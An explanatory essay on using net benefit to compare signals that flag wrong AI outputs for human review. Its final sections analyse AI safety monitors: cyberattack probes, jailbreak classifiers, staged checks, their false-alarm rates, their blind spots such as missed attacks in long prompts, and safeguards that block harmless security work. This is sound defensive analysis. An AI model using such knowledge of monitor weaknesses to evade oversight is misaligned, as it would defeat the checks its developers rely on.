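Net benefit at K = [TP − (K − TP) × p_t/(1 − p_t)] / n

K, n and p_t are the same for every signal, so the signal that puts the most errors in the top K has the highest net benefit. Flores and colleagues show that precision at K (the share of the K outputs that are wrong) and recall at K (the share of all errors that are among the K) rank signals in the same order as net benefit. A company with a fixed review quota can therefore choose between signals without knowing how harmful an error is.

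Deciding whether to use the whole review quota still requires knowing the costs. Precision at K can favour one signal over another even when both are so poor that the employees should do something else. It also assumes that all reviews take about the same time and that all errors are equally worth finding.

Flores and colleagues recommend different measures depending on whether decisions are independent and what the developer knows:

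| | Independent decisions | Fixed quota |
|---|---|---|
| Cost or quota known | Net benefit | Precision or recall at K |
| Cost or quota unknown | Brier score or log loss | AUROC or area under the precision-recall curve |

They classify AUROC as a metric for fixed quotas because it depends only on the order of the scores, as does the choice of the top K cases. Schneider and colleagues prove that the Brier score, log loss and ECE do not reliably rank models by their usefulness for top-K selection, because these metrics can change even when the top K cases stay the same.

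Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, make the link between AUROC and quotas exact. They prove that

average recall over all review budgets = π/2 + (1 − π) × AUROC

where the budget is the share of outputs reviewed and every budget from 0 to 100 percent has equal weight. For the ten scored answers used earlier, with a base rate of 0.40 and an AUROC of 0.79, the average recall is 0.675.

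This average is a poor guide when the quota is unknown but certainly small. The company with 150 reviews has a budget of 1.5 percent, but AUROC weights budgets between 80 and 90 percent as heavily as those below 10 percent.

Gulati and Wunder also found this problem in practice. They had three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters solve mathematics problems from two benchmarks and then judge their own answers. They compared the probability of a "yes" verdict with a probe on the model's activations at the same point. When 5 percent of answers could be reviewed, the probe found a larger share of the errors in all six combinations of model and benchmark, by 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points. For Qwen2.5 on the easier benchmark, comparing AUROCs did not establish a difference between the two signals, but the probe found 9.3 percentage points more of the errors.

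When two models' AUROCs are further apart, the model with the higher AUROC is more likely to also do better under a quota. *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* compares two models that predict hospital readmission, with AUROCs of 0.854 and 0.728. Staff with limited time saw about the same number of patients with either model, but the model with the higher AUROC correctly predicted many more readmissions.

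### How a quota raises the review threshold

At a review threshold of 0.10, the company would ideally review the top three levels of A's score, or 250 outputs. With only 150 reviews, it has to stop after the second level and leave the third unchecked, although 12 percent of the outputs in that level are wrong, which is enough to justify reviewing them. The quota effectively raises the threshold from 0.10 to somewhere between 0.12 and 0.20. With 50 reviews, the effective threshold would be between 0.20 and 0.50.

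The threshold rises because reviewing one output now means giving up a chance to find an error in another. The value of that chance depends on the other outputs waiting for review, so the same output may deserve a review on a quiet day but not on a busy one.

The company can use the same figures to decide whether to hire more reviewers. Going from 50 reviews to 150 finds 20 more errors but adds 80 needless reviews, which raises net benefit by about 11 per 10,000 outputs. The next 100 reviews find 12 more errors, but 88 are needless, so net benefit rises by only about 2.

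So far the company has been able to rank all its outputs before review starts. If customers are waiting for answers, it has to decide whether to defer each draft as it arrives, without knowing what will come later. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies such a system, where the penalty for deferring a case depends on how busy the experts are. The company could start with a threshold of 0.10 and raise it as the queue grows.

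### The rule that selects cases for review

The same uncertainty signal can lead to good or bad use of reviewers' time, depending on how the system selects cases for review. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (Maganti, 2026) tests this on a model that marks blood vessels pixel by pixel in retinal photographs. It compares two signals, both of which measure uncertainty by how much the model's outputs disagree across runs. Monte Carlo dropout runs the model 30 times with random parts of the network switched off, and test-time augmentation runs it on six flipped or rotated copies of the image.

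Maganti combined each signal with three rules for deferring pixels to a person. The first applies the same threshold to every image, the second defers a fixed share of the pixels in each image, and the third lowers the uncertainty score of pixels where the model's prediction is far from 50 percent. The last column of the table shows the share of all errors that each rule defers, calculated from the published error rates.

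| Signal | Rule | Pixels deferred | Fall in error rate of remaining pixels | Errors deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | Same threshold | 33.4% | 26.5% | 51% |
| Dropout | Fixed share | 25.0% | 42.4% | 57% |
| Dropout | Adjusted score | 10.9% | 48.8% | 54% |
| Augmentation | Same threshold | 13.2% | 55.1% | 61% |
| Augmentation | Fixed share | 25.0% | 79.5% | 85% |
| Augmentation | Adjusted score | 12.1% | 55.1% | 60% |

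Maganti states that the best rule removes about 80 percent of errors and that a naive rule using the same uncertainty removes only a third as much. The results don't support this comparison, because the 79.5 percent reduction comes from augmentation and the 26.5 percent reduction from dropout. With augmentation alone, the reduction ranged from 55 to 80 percent, and the larger reduction required deferring about twice as many pixels.

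The dropout results are better evidence that the rule matters. The adjusted score deferred slightly more of the errors than the single threshold did, with only a third as many deferrals. The study lists the same AUROC, 0.722, for all three dropout rules because it calculates it from the original uncertainty scores. But the adjusted score reorders the pixels, so it is arguably a new signal. The test set also had only 20 images.

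A fixed share per image makes the workload predictable, but it assigns as many reviews to an easy image as to a hard one. A company would have the same problem if it gave each department the same number of reviews when some departments' drafts contained more errors.

### Which errors are worth a review

Two signals can find the same number of errors and still differ in usefulness, because reviewers can't correct every error they find. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a test set of 720 answers, half of them wrong, and allowed 144 reviews. One queue ranked answers by estimated risk of error. The other ranked them by that risk multiplied by estimates of how easy the error would be to correct and how serious it was.

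Both queues filled nearly all 144 places with wrong answers, so their precision was almost the same. But the source material was enough to correct only about 43 of the errors in the first queue, compared with 102 in the second. *Intervention effects based on potential benefit* (Levis, Ben-Michael and Kennedy, 2024) concludes more generally that when capacity is limited, the average outcome is best if the people with the most to gain from an intervention get it first.

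The result from Park and colleagues depends on what reviewers can do with an error. The researchers inserted the errors themselves, used fixed rules instead of real reviewers to decide which ones were correctable, and gave no credit for withholding a wrong answer. A company that can withhold wrong answers would gain little from the second queue. When the researchers weighted errors by seriousness, that queue also left more harm unreviewed, because many serious errors were hard to correct.

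Confident errors may also deserve priority, since users are less likely to question them. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tests signals on financial questions. When 20 percent of answers were reviewed, signals based on the model's output caught 7 to 25 percent of the confident wrong answers, and probes on the model's internal activations caught 26 to 40 percent. Picking at random would catch about 20 percent. Output signals are at a disadvantage here because an answer that looks confident gets a low uncertainty score.

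### False alarms and attention

Frequent false alarms can make reviewers less attentive. Hospital staff who hear many false alarms may respond more slowly or ignore some alarms, a problem known as alarm fatigue. In laboratory experiments, people searching images for targets also tend to miss a larger share of them when they are rare.

Net benefit omits this effect unless the analyst models it, because it counts a flagged error as caught even if the reviewer then approves the output. If reviewers recognize a share s of the errors they see, a review is worthwhile only when

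probability of error × s ≥ p_t

About 20 percent of signal B's flags are correct, so at a threshold of 0.1, reviewers have to recognize at least half of the errors it flags for the flags to be worth checking. The company can estimate this share, s, by adding outputs with known errors to the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch.

If s falls as false alarms increase, employees may review more outputs without finding more errors. Suppose they review the top 150 outputs by A's graded score, of which 30 percent are wrong, and recognize 95 percent of the errors. They would find about 43 of the 45 errors. If the company extended the reviews to 250 outputs, of which 23 percent are wrong, and recognition fell to 75 percent, they would still find about 43 errors, but out of 57.

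## Where do the costs come from, and how precise is the estimate?

The review threshold p_t comes from asking people how many needless reviews they would accept to catch one error, and their answers vary. Estimates of net benefit are also imprecise because a developer can label only a limited number of outputs. If errors are rare, a test on 1,000 outputs may not show whether a signal is better than no review.

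### Asking for a threshold

In *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016) suggest asking doctors for the largest number of biopsies they would do to find one cancer. A urologist who answers "ten" accepts nine needless biopsies for each cancer found. The odds at the threshold are then 1 to 9, so p_t is 0.1. In general, someone who would accept k needless reviews per error caught has a threshold of

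p_t = 1/(k + 1)

The same question works for AI outputs. If a manager would have employees check nine correct drafts to catch one wrong one, the threshold is 1/10, or 0.1. If the manager would have them check 19, the threshold is 0.05.

The urologist in the 2016 paper also gives a range. Some colleagues might biopsy at a risk of 6 or 7 percent, but the urologist thinks nobody should at less than 5 percent. Roughly 5 percent of all 70-year-olds have high-grade cancer, and about 4 percent of biopsies cause an infection. A patient who is older or dislikes medical procedures might agree to a biopsy only at a risk of 15 percent, and few would refuse one at more than 20 percent. The decision curve therefore runs from 5 to 20 percent. Researchers only have to rule out unreasonable thresholds, not find the correct one, and they should do this before they see the results.

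A company can look for similar limits in what it already does. If it thinks every draft about refunds is worth checking, and 4 percent of those drafts are wrong, its threshold for refunds is at most 4 percent.

The analyst should subtract from the net benefit any cost that the signal adds to every output, flagged or not, as with a burdensome medical test. Sampling ten answers to measure agreement costs little, but the net benefit of flagging is also small when errors are rare, so this cost can still matter.

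### Who should choose?

The people who pay for reviews are often not the people harmed by errors. Suppose a review costs a company $5, and a wrong draft costs the company $20 and the customer another $200. If the company counts only its own losses, it should review a draft when the probability of error is at least 5/20, or 25 percent. If it also counts the customer's, the threshold is 5/220, or about 2.3 percent.

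In the earlier example of 1,000 drafts in three groups, the error rates were 2, 16 and 40 percent. At the higher threshold, the company reviews only the worst 100 drafts and sends out 60 wrong ones. At the lower threshold, it reviews 400 and sends out 12 wrong ones. The 300 extra reviews cost the company $1,500 and save it $960, so it loses $540. Its customers avoid $9,600 in losses.

Comparing signals by net benefit at both the company's and its customers' thresholds can show whether their disagreement about whose losses should count affects the choice of signal. If the same signal is best at both thresholds, they disagree only about the cutoff. Net benefit can't be used to decide whose losses should count.

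Vickers and colleagues think patients don't need to help set the range for a study, because a doctor can allow for different preferences. But doctors may misjudge what patients want. In *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013) asked 75 patients and 50 healthcare professionals to choose between two versions of a scan for bowel cancer. One version found more cancers but raised more false alarms, each of which would lead to an unnecessary colonoscopy.

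| | Needless colonoscopies accepted per extra case (median) | Implied threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Patients, cancer | 4,250 | 0.02% |
| Professionals, cancer | 1,250 | 0.08% |
| Patients, polyps | 22 | 4% |
| Professionals, polyps | 6 | 14% |

Patients' thresholds were about a third of the professionals' in both cases, so a range based only on the professionals' answers could leave out many patients' thresholds.

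The exact numbers are less reliable. The patients' median for cancer was also the highest number on offer, and 38 percent of patients would have accepted even more false alarms. The researchers had told them that one colonoscopy in 500 perforates the bowel, so 4,250 of them would cause eight or nine perforations to find one extra cancer. When people accepted every offer for cancer, the researchers showed them more slides about the harms, and 16 of 47 then changed their answers, so the wording of the question matters. *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis* (Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues, 2010) proposes setting thresholds by asking people how much regret they expect to feel, because real decisions routinely violate the expected utility theory behind decision curves.

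### When costs are uncertain or vary

A common objection is that nobody knows the costs well enough to name a threshold. Estienne and colleagues note that the cost of rejecting an answer may vary between applications, users and individual cases, and that researchers introduced areas under accuracy-coverage curves to avoid specifying that cost.

A rough estimate of the costs is often enough, because the analyst can work out where the decision would change. In the 2016 paper, biopsying 100 men finds 25 high-grade cancers and leads to 75 needless biopsies. Using a blood marker to select men for biopsy finds 22 cancers and leads to 50 needless biopsies. The marker therefore misses three cancers and avoids 25 needless biopsies, or about eight per missed cancer. Doctors who would accept nine needless biopsies to find one cancer and those who would accept 19 should therefore both biopsy everyone.

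Choosing a signal by AUROC still involves a trade-off between needless reviews and missed errors. In the earlier comparison, when 1 percent of outputs were wrong, choosing signal A over signal B for its higher AUROC meant accepting about 59 needless reviews per extra error caught. A company could make this trade without noticing, even if it would have refused when asked. This argument has less force against a researcher who reports AUROC only to describe a signal and leaves the choice to others, but whoever uses the signal will need some threshold. Vickers and colleagues point out in their 2019 guide that a predicted risk of 40 percent can't help anyone decide if nobody can tell whether it is high or low.

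A single threshold does cause losses when the harm of an error varies from case to case. Suppose the company has 1,000 drafts about refunds and 4,000 about general questions, and the signal sorts both kinds into the same three groups in the same proportions. The company would accept 19 needless reviews to catch an error about a refund, but only four for an error about a general question. The table gives the value of reviewing each group, measured in needless reviews so that the two kinds of draft are comparable.

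| Error rate in group | Refunds, p_t = 0.05 | General questions, p_t = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | −360 | −2,160 |
| 16% | 660 | −240 |
| 40% | 700 | 400 |

With the best single threshold, the company reviews the top two groups of both kinds of case, for a total of 1,520. With separate thresholds, it skips the middle group of general questions, and the total rises to 1,760. Separate thresholds are practical when the system can distinguish the two kinds of case before review.

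A full decision analysis makes sense when one ratio can't describe the consequences, for example if errors range from trivial to disastrous or reviews cause harmful delays. The 2019 guide also recommends considering one when the decision curve gives no clear answer. The analyst estimates each probability and cost separately, then checks how far each would have to move to change the decision. Vickers and three colleagues describe such an analysis in *Decision curve analysis*, their 2023 paper on confidence intervals. It concerned steroids for pregnant women at risk of premature birth who had a respiratory infection. The central estimate of the risk of intensive care with steroids was 22 percent, and withholding steroids would have been the better choice only if that risk had reached 32 percent.

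### Sampling error

Net benefit is an average over cases, so its standard error is easy to calculate. Each output contributes one of three values:

- 1 if the signal flags it and it is wrong
- −p_t/(1 − p_t) if the signal flags it and it is right
- 0 if the signal does not flag it

The mean of these values is the net benefit, and the standard error is their standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of outputs, n.

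Signal B catches half of all errors and flags 2 percent of correct outputs. When 1 percent of outputs are wrong and p_t is 0.1, its net benefit is 0.0028, with a standard deviation of 0.072 per output.

| Labelled outputs | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0023 | −0.0017 to 0.0073 |
| 10,000 | 0.0007 | 0.0014 to 0.0042 |

With 1,000 outputs, the interval includes zero, so the signal could be worse than reviewing nothing. The company would need about 2,600 outputs for the interval to exclude zero. The estimate is imprecise because 1,000 outputs contain only about ten errors, of which the signal catches about five. Catching two more or two fewer would change the net benefit by 0.002.

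This formula fails if the signal flags nothing in the sample, because every output then contributes 0 and the interval has no width. The bootstrap, which recalculates net benefit on many random samples drawn with replacement from the data, has the same weakness. In simulations from *Bayesian Decision Curve Analysis with bayesDCA* (2023), bootstrap and Bayesian 95 percent intervals both contained the true net benefit about 95 percent of the time in most settings. But in a setting with few positive predictions, the bootstrap intervals contained it less often as the threshold rose, and almost never at a threshold of 75 percent.

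To compare two policies, the analyst should calculate the difference for each case and then the standard error of those differences. Comparing the policies' separate confidence intervals can be misleading, because a sample with unusually few errors lowers the net benefit of both. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) illustrates this with the prostate data. At a threshold of 15 percent, the interval was 0.092 to 0.167 for biopsying everyone and 0.128 to 0.196 for the model. These overlap, but the interval for the difference was 0.017 to 0.049, which clearly favours the model.

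### Should the interval affect the choice?

Researchers disagree about what to do when the interval for a difference includes zero. Vickers and colleagues argued in 2023 that this shouldn't affect the immediate choice. In their example, a statistician has to catch a train and can take either of two buses. Past data suggest a 70 percent chance of arriving on time with the first bus and 67 percent with the second, and the difference is far from statistically significant. The statistician still has to take a bus, so the first is the better choice.

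They also show how much data a significance test would require. In their example, a prostate biopsy model tested on 600 men had a net benefit of 0.167 at a 10 percent threshold, compared with 0.157 for biopsying everyone. That difference is equivalent to nine fewer biopsies per 100 men with no extra missed cancers, but the p value was 0.058. For reasonable power, a study would need four or five times as many men at that threshold, about 12,000 at 7.5 percent, and more than 250,000 at 5 percent. Comparing two models could require millions of men.

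The largest of these numbers occur at thresholds where the two policies have almost the same net benefit, so choosing the wrong one would do little harm per patient.

Marsh, Janes and Pepe, however, argue in *Statistical inference for net benefit measures in biomarker validation studies* (2020) that researchers should consider intervals when deciding whether to test a biomarker in practice, abandon it or collect more data. In 2008, Vickers and colleagues themselves accepted that doctors might want more certainty before replacing an established practice. The 2023 paper also says that uncertainty can justify further research, and that there should be good statistical evidence for a model before anyone draws its decision curve.

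The bus example fits a company that already has two signals running and must choose between them. It fits less well if the company has no signal yet, because installing one takes money and effort that net benefit leaves out unless the analyst subtracts them.

Vickers and colleagues prefer two other ways to express uncertainty. The first is the probability that a policy is the best one. After a test on 1,000 outputs, the probability that using signal B is better than reviewing nothing is about 89 percent, which is high enough for a provisional choice. This figure assumes the company had no prior reason to favour either policy.

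The second is the value of information, which is how much the company could expect to gain by learning more before it decides. For signal B, learning the true net benefit would be worth about 0.00012 caught errors per output. Over 10,000 future outputs, that is about one error, so further testing is hardly worthwhile. Over a million, it is about 120 errors, and the company values catching them as much as avoiding 1,100 needless reviews. If labelling an output takes as long as a review, the company should then label at most about 1,100 more outputs.

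*Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) applies both ideas to choosing a study's sample size. One rule requires a sample large enough to give a desired probability of identifying the best policy, and another is based on the value of information.

### Overfitting

Testing a model on the same data used to develop it biases the result, and a larger sample removes that bias only if it is large relative to the model's complexity. In an extreme example from the 2008 paper, a model built from 20 columns of random numbers on 500 patients, 50 of whom have the disease, typically gets an AUROC of about 0.70 instead of 0.50.

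Vickers and colleagues tested three corrections. The bootstrap correction refits the model on random samples of the data, measures how much better each refitted model does on its own sample than on the original data, and subtracts the average difference. Tenfold cross-validation splits the patients into ten groups and predicts the risks in each group with a model fitted on the other nine. Twofold cross-validation does the same with two groups. They repeated each procedure 200 times and averaged the results.

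The table shows the average net benefit at a 25 percent threshold in samples of different sizes. The full data gave the best estimate, 0.117.

| Correction | 100 cancers | 50 cancers | 20 cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.122 | 0.123 | 0.130 |
| Bootstrap | 0.117 | 0.114 | 0.107 |
| Twofold cross-validation | 0.116 | 0.113 | 0.092 |
| Tenfold cross-validation | 0.117 | 0.117 | 0.110 |

Vickers and colleagues recommend repeated tenfold cross-validation. Twofold cross-validation does worst in small samples, probably because it fits each model on only half the data. They found little bias to correct when there were more than 20 events per variable in the model.

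An estimate from a small sample is still imprecise after the bias is corrected. With 20 cancers, 90 percent of the tenfold estimates fell between 0.053 and 0.171, a spread many times larger than the bias.

A signal such as average token probability involves no fitting, so it can't overfit by itself. But a developer can introduce the same bias by using the test data to train a probe, recalibrate scores, tune a cutoff or pick the best of several signals. Suppose a developer tests ten signals on 1,000 outputs, and each signal has a true net benefit of zero and an independent sampling error as large as signal B's. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 0.0035, which is more than signal B's true net benefit. Testing the selected signal on new labelled outputs removes this bias.

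### Wrong labels

All these calculations assume that the labels are correct. Estienne and colleagues found that automatic labels for TriviaQA were often wrong, and that this changed which signal looked best. They compared two sets of labels for answers to the same 455 questions. The automatic method counted a response as correct if it contained a reference answer. If it didn't, Gemini 3 Flash was used to decide whether the response meant the same as the reference answer. For the other set, the researchers checked the answers to 199 questions by hand. They didn't check the remaining 256 because every system's answer contained a reference answer.

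The automatic method marked about 168 of Ministral 3 8B's answers wrong, but hand-checking found 108 wrong. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the counts were 34 and 20. The table shows the effect on AUROC and on ECUAS with n = 0, the cost measure that penalizes confident mistakes most. Lower ECUAS is better.

| Model and signal | AUROC, automatic | AUROC, by hand | ECUAS, automatic | ECUAS, by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
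| Ministral, answer probability | 0.864 | 0.880 | 0.644 | 0.584 |
| Ministral, P(True) | 0.807 | 0.895 | 0.800 | 0.430 |
| Ministral, stated confidence | 0.651 | 0.658 | 0.744 | 0.594 |
| Gemini Pro, answer probability | 0.687 | 0.729 | 0.329 | 0.278 |
| Gemini Pro, P(True) | 0.597 | 0.700 | 0.701 | 0.368 |
| Gemini Pro, stated confidence | 0.686 | 0.780 | 0.465 | 0.185 |

With automatic labels, answer probability was the best signal for both models on both measures, though its lead on AUROC for Gemini Pro was narrow. With hand-checked labels, P(True) was best for Ministral and stated confidence was best for Gemini Pro. ECUAS is especially sensitive to labeling errors, because a right answer with 99.99 percent confidence receives almost no penalty if labeled correctly but a penalty of about nine points if mislabeled as wrong.

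Net benefit at a fixed threshold depends only on the labels of flagged outputs, because an unflagged output contributes zero whether its label is right or wrong. Signal B flags about 248 of 10,000 outputs, few enough for a company to check by hand. To compare two signals, the company needs to check only the outputs that one flags and the other doesn't. Comparing a signal with reviewing everything is harder, because that comparison depends on the labels of all the unflagged outputs.

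Wrong labels among the flagged outputs can greatly distort the estimated net benefit. Signal B flags 248 outputs, of which 50 are errors and 198 are false alarms. If an automatic grader marked 50 of the false alarms as errors, perhaps because unusual wording causes mistakes in both the signal and the grader, the estimated net benefit would be 0.0084, three times the true value.

### Disagreement about individual cases

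Even with perfect labels and a large sample, a good average result doesn't mean a signal is reliable for each output. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, using models that estimate whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. They combined 33 ways of building the model, six ways of handling the data and training data from three hospitals, which gave 594 scenarios. For each scenario, they trained one model on each of 100 random samples. They then applied all 59,400 models to the same 100 patients.

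The models discriminated well, with an average AUROC of 0.93 when each was trained on 10,000 cases. But for a typical patient, the middle 95 percent of the risk estimates spanned 0.39, for example from 0.05 to 0.44. At a threshold of 10 percent, an average of 11 percent of the models, out of a possible 50 percent, disagreed with the majority about what to do for a given patient.

This disagreement was 12 percent with 400 training cases, and more data did little to reduce it. When the researchers varied only the random sample, disagreement fell from 6 to 1 percent as the training data grew. An ordinary confidence interval reflects only this smaller uncertainty from sampling. The larger part came from choices that developers make once, usually without reporting alternatives. The extra training data were synthetic records that the researchers generated to resemble those of real patients.

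Barreñada and colleagues argue that a model can still be worth using if it improves outcomes on average. The median model had positive clinical utility, but some models did worse than a default policy, and the test set was small, at 100 patients. Two AI signals could likewise have the same net benefit but flag different drafts. The company might have no reason to prefer either, but its choice would determine which customers receive wrong answers.

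## What would net benefit change in monitoring for rare harmful behaviour?

When harmful behaviour is very rare, nearly all of a monitor's flags can be false alarms even if its AUROC is high. Net benefit shows how valuable catching a harmful case must be to justify those false alarms. Some AI laboratories already build such a judgement into their evaluations by assigning weights to missed cases and false alarms or by capping the false positive rate.

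A monitor is a signal that flags exchanges (a prompt and the model's response) in which a user misuses the model or the model itself does something harmful. Depending on the system, a flag blocks the response, triggers a second check or alerts a person.

### One harmful exchange in 100,000

Suppose one exchange in 100,000 is harmful, and a monitor has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. Ten million exchanges include 100 harmful ones. The monitor catches 90 of them and raises about 10,000 false alarms, or about 111 per catch, so only about 0.9 percent of its flags are correct. It is therefore better than flagging nothing only if catching one harmful exchange justifies more than about 111 false alarms, which means a review threshold below about 0.9 percent.

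If the false positive rate falls tenfold, to 0.01 percent, the monitor raises about 1,000 false alarms. About 8 percent of its flags are then correct, and a catch has to be worth only 11 false alarms for the monitor to have a positive net benefit.

This reduction in false alarms raises AUROC by less than 0.0005, from 0.9495 to just under 0.95. Increasing sensitivity to 100 percent instead would raise AUROC to 0.9995 but lower the break-even value of a catch only from 111 false alarms to 100. Reducing false alarms is the better improvement if a catch is worth less than about 900 false alarms, and increasing sensitivity is better if it is worth more.

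The other default policy is to flag everything, for example by blocking every request on a topic. That would catch the ten harmful exchanges the monitor misses, but it would also raise almost ten million more false alarms. The table shows how many false alarms a catch must be worth for the monitor to be better than both defaults.

| Base rate | 0.1% false positives | 0.01% false positives |
|---|---|---|
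| 1 in 10,000 | 11 to 100,000 | 1.1 to 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 111 to 1 million | 11 to 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,111 to 10 million | 111 to 10 million |

### Google DeepMind's weights

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind tested monitors that look for requests for help with cyberattacks. Some were probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and others were LLMs prompted to classify each request. The results informed the probes that Google has since deployed on Gemini.

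The researchers scored each monitor by a weighted average of its error rates and used the same weights to set the probes' thresholds. The weights were 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 2 for false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions, and 5 for missed attacks.

This looks as if a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. But the weights apply to rates, and one percent of ordinary traffic is far more exchanges than one percent of attacks. Leaving aside the cybersecurity questions, the implied value of a catch is

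value of a catch = (weight on misses / weight on false alarms) × (1 − π)/π

| Base rate | Weight of 5 on misses | Weight of 1 on misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 false alarms | 20 false alarms |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 100,000 | 20,000 |

Kramár and colleagues first used a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 because the monitors were missing too many attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a prompted classifier, has the lowest weighted error with a weight of 5 but only the eighth lowest with a weight of 1. A probe that missed 92 percent of the attacks in very long prompts ranks third with a weight of 1.

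The choice between Flash and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro depends on the weight. Averaged over the test sets, Flash raised false alarms on 0.50 percent of ordinary traffic and missed 11.5 percent of attacks, while Pro raised them on 0.23 percent and missed 19.0 percent. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, using Flash instead of Pro means about 3,600 more false alarms for each additional attack caught. Pro is therefore better under the first weight, which allows 2,000 false alarms per attack caught, and Flash is better under the second, which allows 10,000.

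### Anthropic's false positive budget

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used a fixed false positive budget instead. Anthropic's monitors screen for jailbreaks, here meaning prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards and obtain information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers set thresholds so that a classifier would refuse 0.1 percent of exchanges in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and then compared how many attacks succeeded.

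If two monitors have the same false positive rate, the one with higher sensitivity has the higher net benefit, whatever the base rate or the value of a catch. A laboratory with a fixed budget can therefore choose between monitors without estimating either, although setting the budget still requires a judgement about costs.

The budget didn't carry over exactly to Anthropic's own traffic. The table compares four systems. Red-teamers, people who attack a system to test it, searched for high-risk vulnerabilities. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions from a model behind the safeguards.

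| System | Refusals in production | Relative computing cost | Vulnerabilities found | Red-team queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and output | 0.073% | 100 | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 0.038% | 150 | 2 | 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 0.036% | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 0.050% | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 |

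The last system uses by far the least compute, and red-teamers found vulnerabilities in it at the lowest rate. But the evidence that it is more robust is weaker than the rates suggest. If it were only as robust as the first system, red-teamers would still have found at most one vulnerability in 198,000 queries about 12 percent of the time.

The last system also refuses about 1,400 more exchanges per 10 million than the third. Those refusals are worthwhile only if the system stops enough additional attacks, which vulnerabilities per query don't measure. Calculating net benefit would require each system's sensitivity at its production refusal rate.

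Significance tests can also hide the harm done by false alarms. In 2025 Anthropic reported that an earlier version of these classifiers did not raise refusals on production traffic by a statistically significant amount. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the increase on harmless queries at 0.38 percent. If one exchange in 100,000 is an attack and the classifiers stop 95 percent of attacks, they cause 400 needless refusals for each attack they stop.

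### When a false alarm costs less

A laboratory can accept more false alarms if each does less harm. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it tuned the safeguards to be cautious, and they triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. For some topics, a flagged request went to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the user still got a response.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, reports the share of harmful cybersecurity examples that the safeguards flag and how often they block defensive work. Anthropic states that it accepted a wider safety margin, and therefore more blocked harmless requests, because the model is better at cyberattacks. In net benefit terms, catching a harmful request had become more valuable, so the review threshold should fall. The system card doesn't put a number on that value. The safeguards also got the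 top score on the harmful examples, so that test can't show whether a lower threshold would catch more.

Separate false-alarm rates for defensive security work matter because the overall rate can be low even when security professionals are flagged often. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments flagged 0.7 percent of short ordinary prompts but 6.7 percent of short, harmless cybersecurity questions. If those questions make up 1 percent of traffic, the overall rate is still below 0.8 percent, but security professionals get false alarms almost ten times as often as other users.

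### Checking in two stages

In staged monitoring, a signal that takes little compute screens every exchange and escalates only the suspicious ones to a more compute-intensive check. Anthropic explains that the first stage can have a high false positive rate because it escalates exchanges instead of refusing them. In the last system in the table above, the probe escalated about 5.5 percent of production traffic, and the system refused fewer than one in 100 of the escalated exchanges.

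Let s₁ be the share of harmful exchanges that the first stage escalates and f₁ the share of harmless ones. Let s₂ and f₂ be the shares of those escalated exchanges that the second stage flags. If a catch is worth k false alarms and each second check costs c catches, then

Net benefit = π × s₁ × s₂ − (1 − π) × f₁ × f₂ / k − c × [π × s₁ + (1 − π) × f₁]

The table shows this calculation for 10 million exchanges, 100 of them harmful. The probe escalates 95 of the harmful exchanges and 5 percent of the harmless ones. The classifier then flags 90 of those 95 and 1 percent of the harmless exchanges that were escalated. The probe could also work alone with a stricter threshold. A classifier check is treated as 1/500 as bad as a false alarm. The detection rates are invented, except for the rough shares of exchanges escalated and refused.

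| | Probe alone | Classifier on everything | Probe, then classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier checks | 0 | 10,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Harmful exchanges caught | 70 | 95 | 90 |
| False alarms | 10,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Cost of checks, in false alarms | 0 | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| Net benefit, catch worth 1,000 false alarms | 60 | 65 | 84 |
| Net benefit, catch worth 10,000 | 69 | 92 | 89 |

The two-stage design is better than running the classifier on everything unless catching one harmful exchange justifies more than 4,800 false alarms. Above that ratio, the five harmful exchanges that the first stage misses outweigh the false alarms it avoids. The second stage can't recover those exchanges, so a laboratory should set the first threshold low enough to escalate almost every known attack.

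The result also depends on how much effort the second check takes. If a person did it and each check counted as a twentieth of a false alarm, 500,000 checks would count as 25,000 false alarms. If one catch were worth 1,000 false alarms, the net benefit would drop from 84 to 60, no better than the probe alone.

A laboratory has to measure s₂ and f₂ on escalated exchanges, because a second monitor adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with a classifier's scores than two classifiers' scores did with each other. They combine the probe's and the classifier's scores to make the final decision.

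Kramár and colleagues use a different design, in which the probe clears low-scoring exchanges, flags high-scoring ones and sends the rest to an LLM. Combining a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. Sending more exchanges to the LLM eventually made the results worse. The margins of error are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

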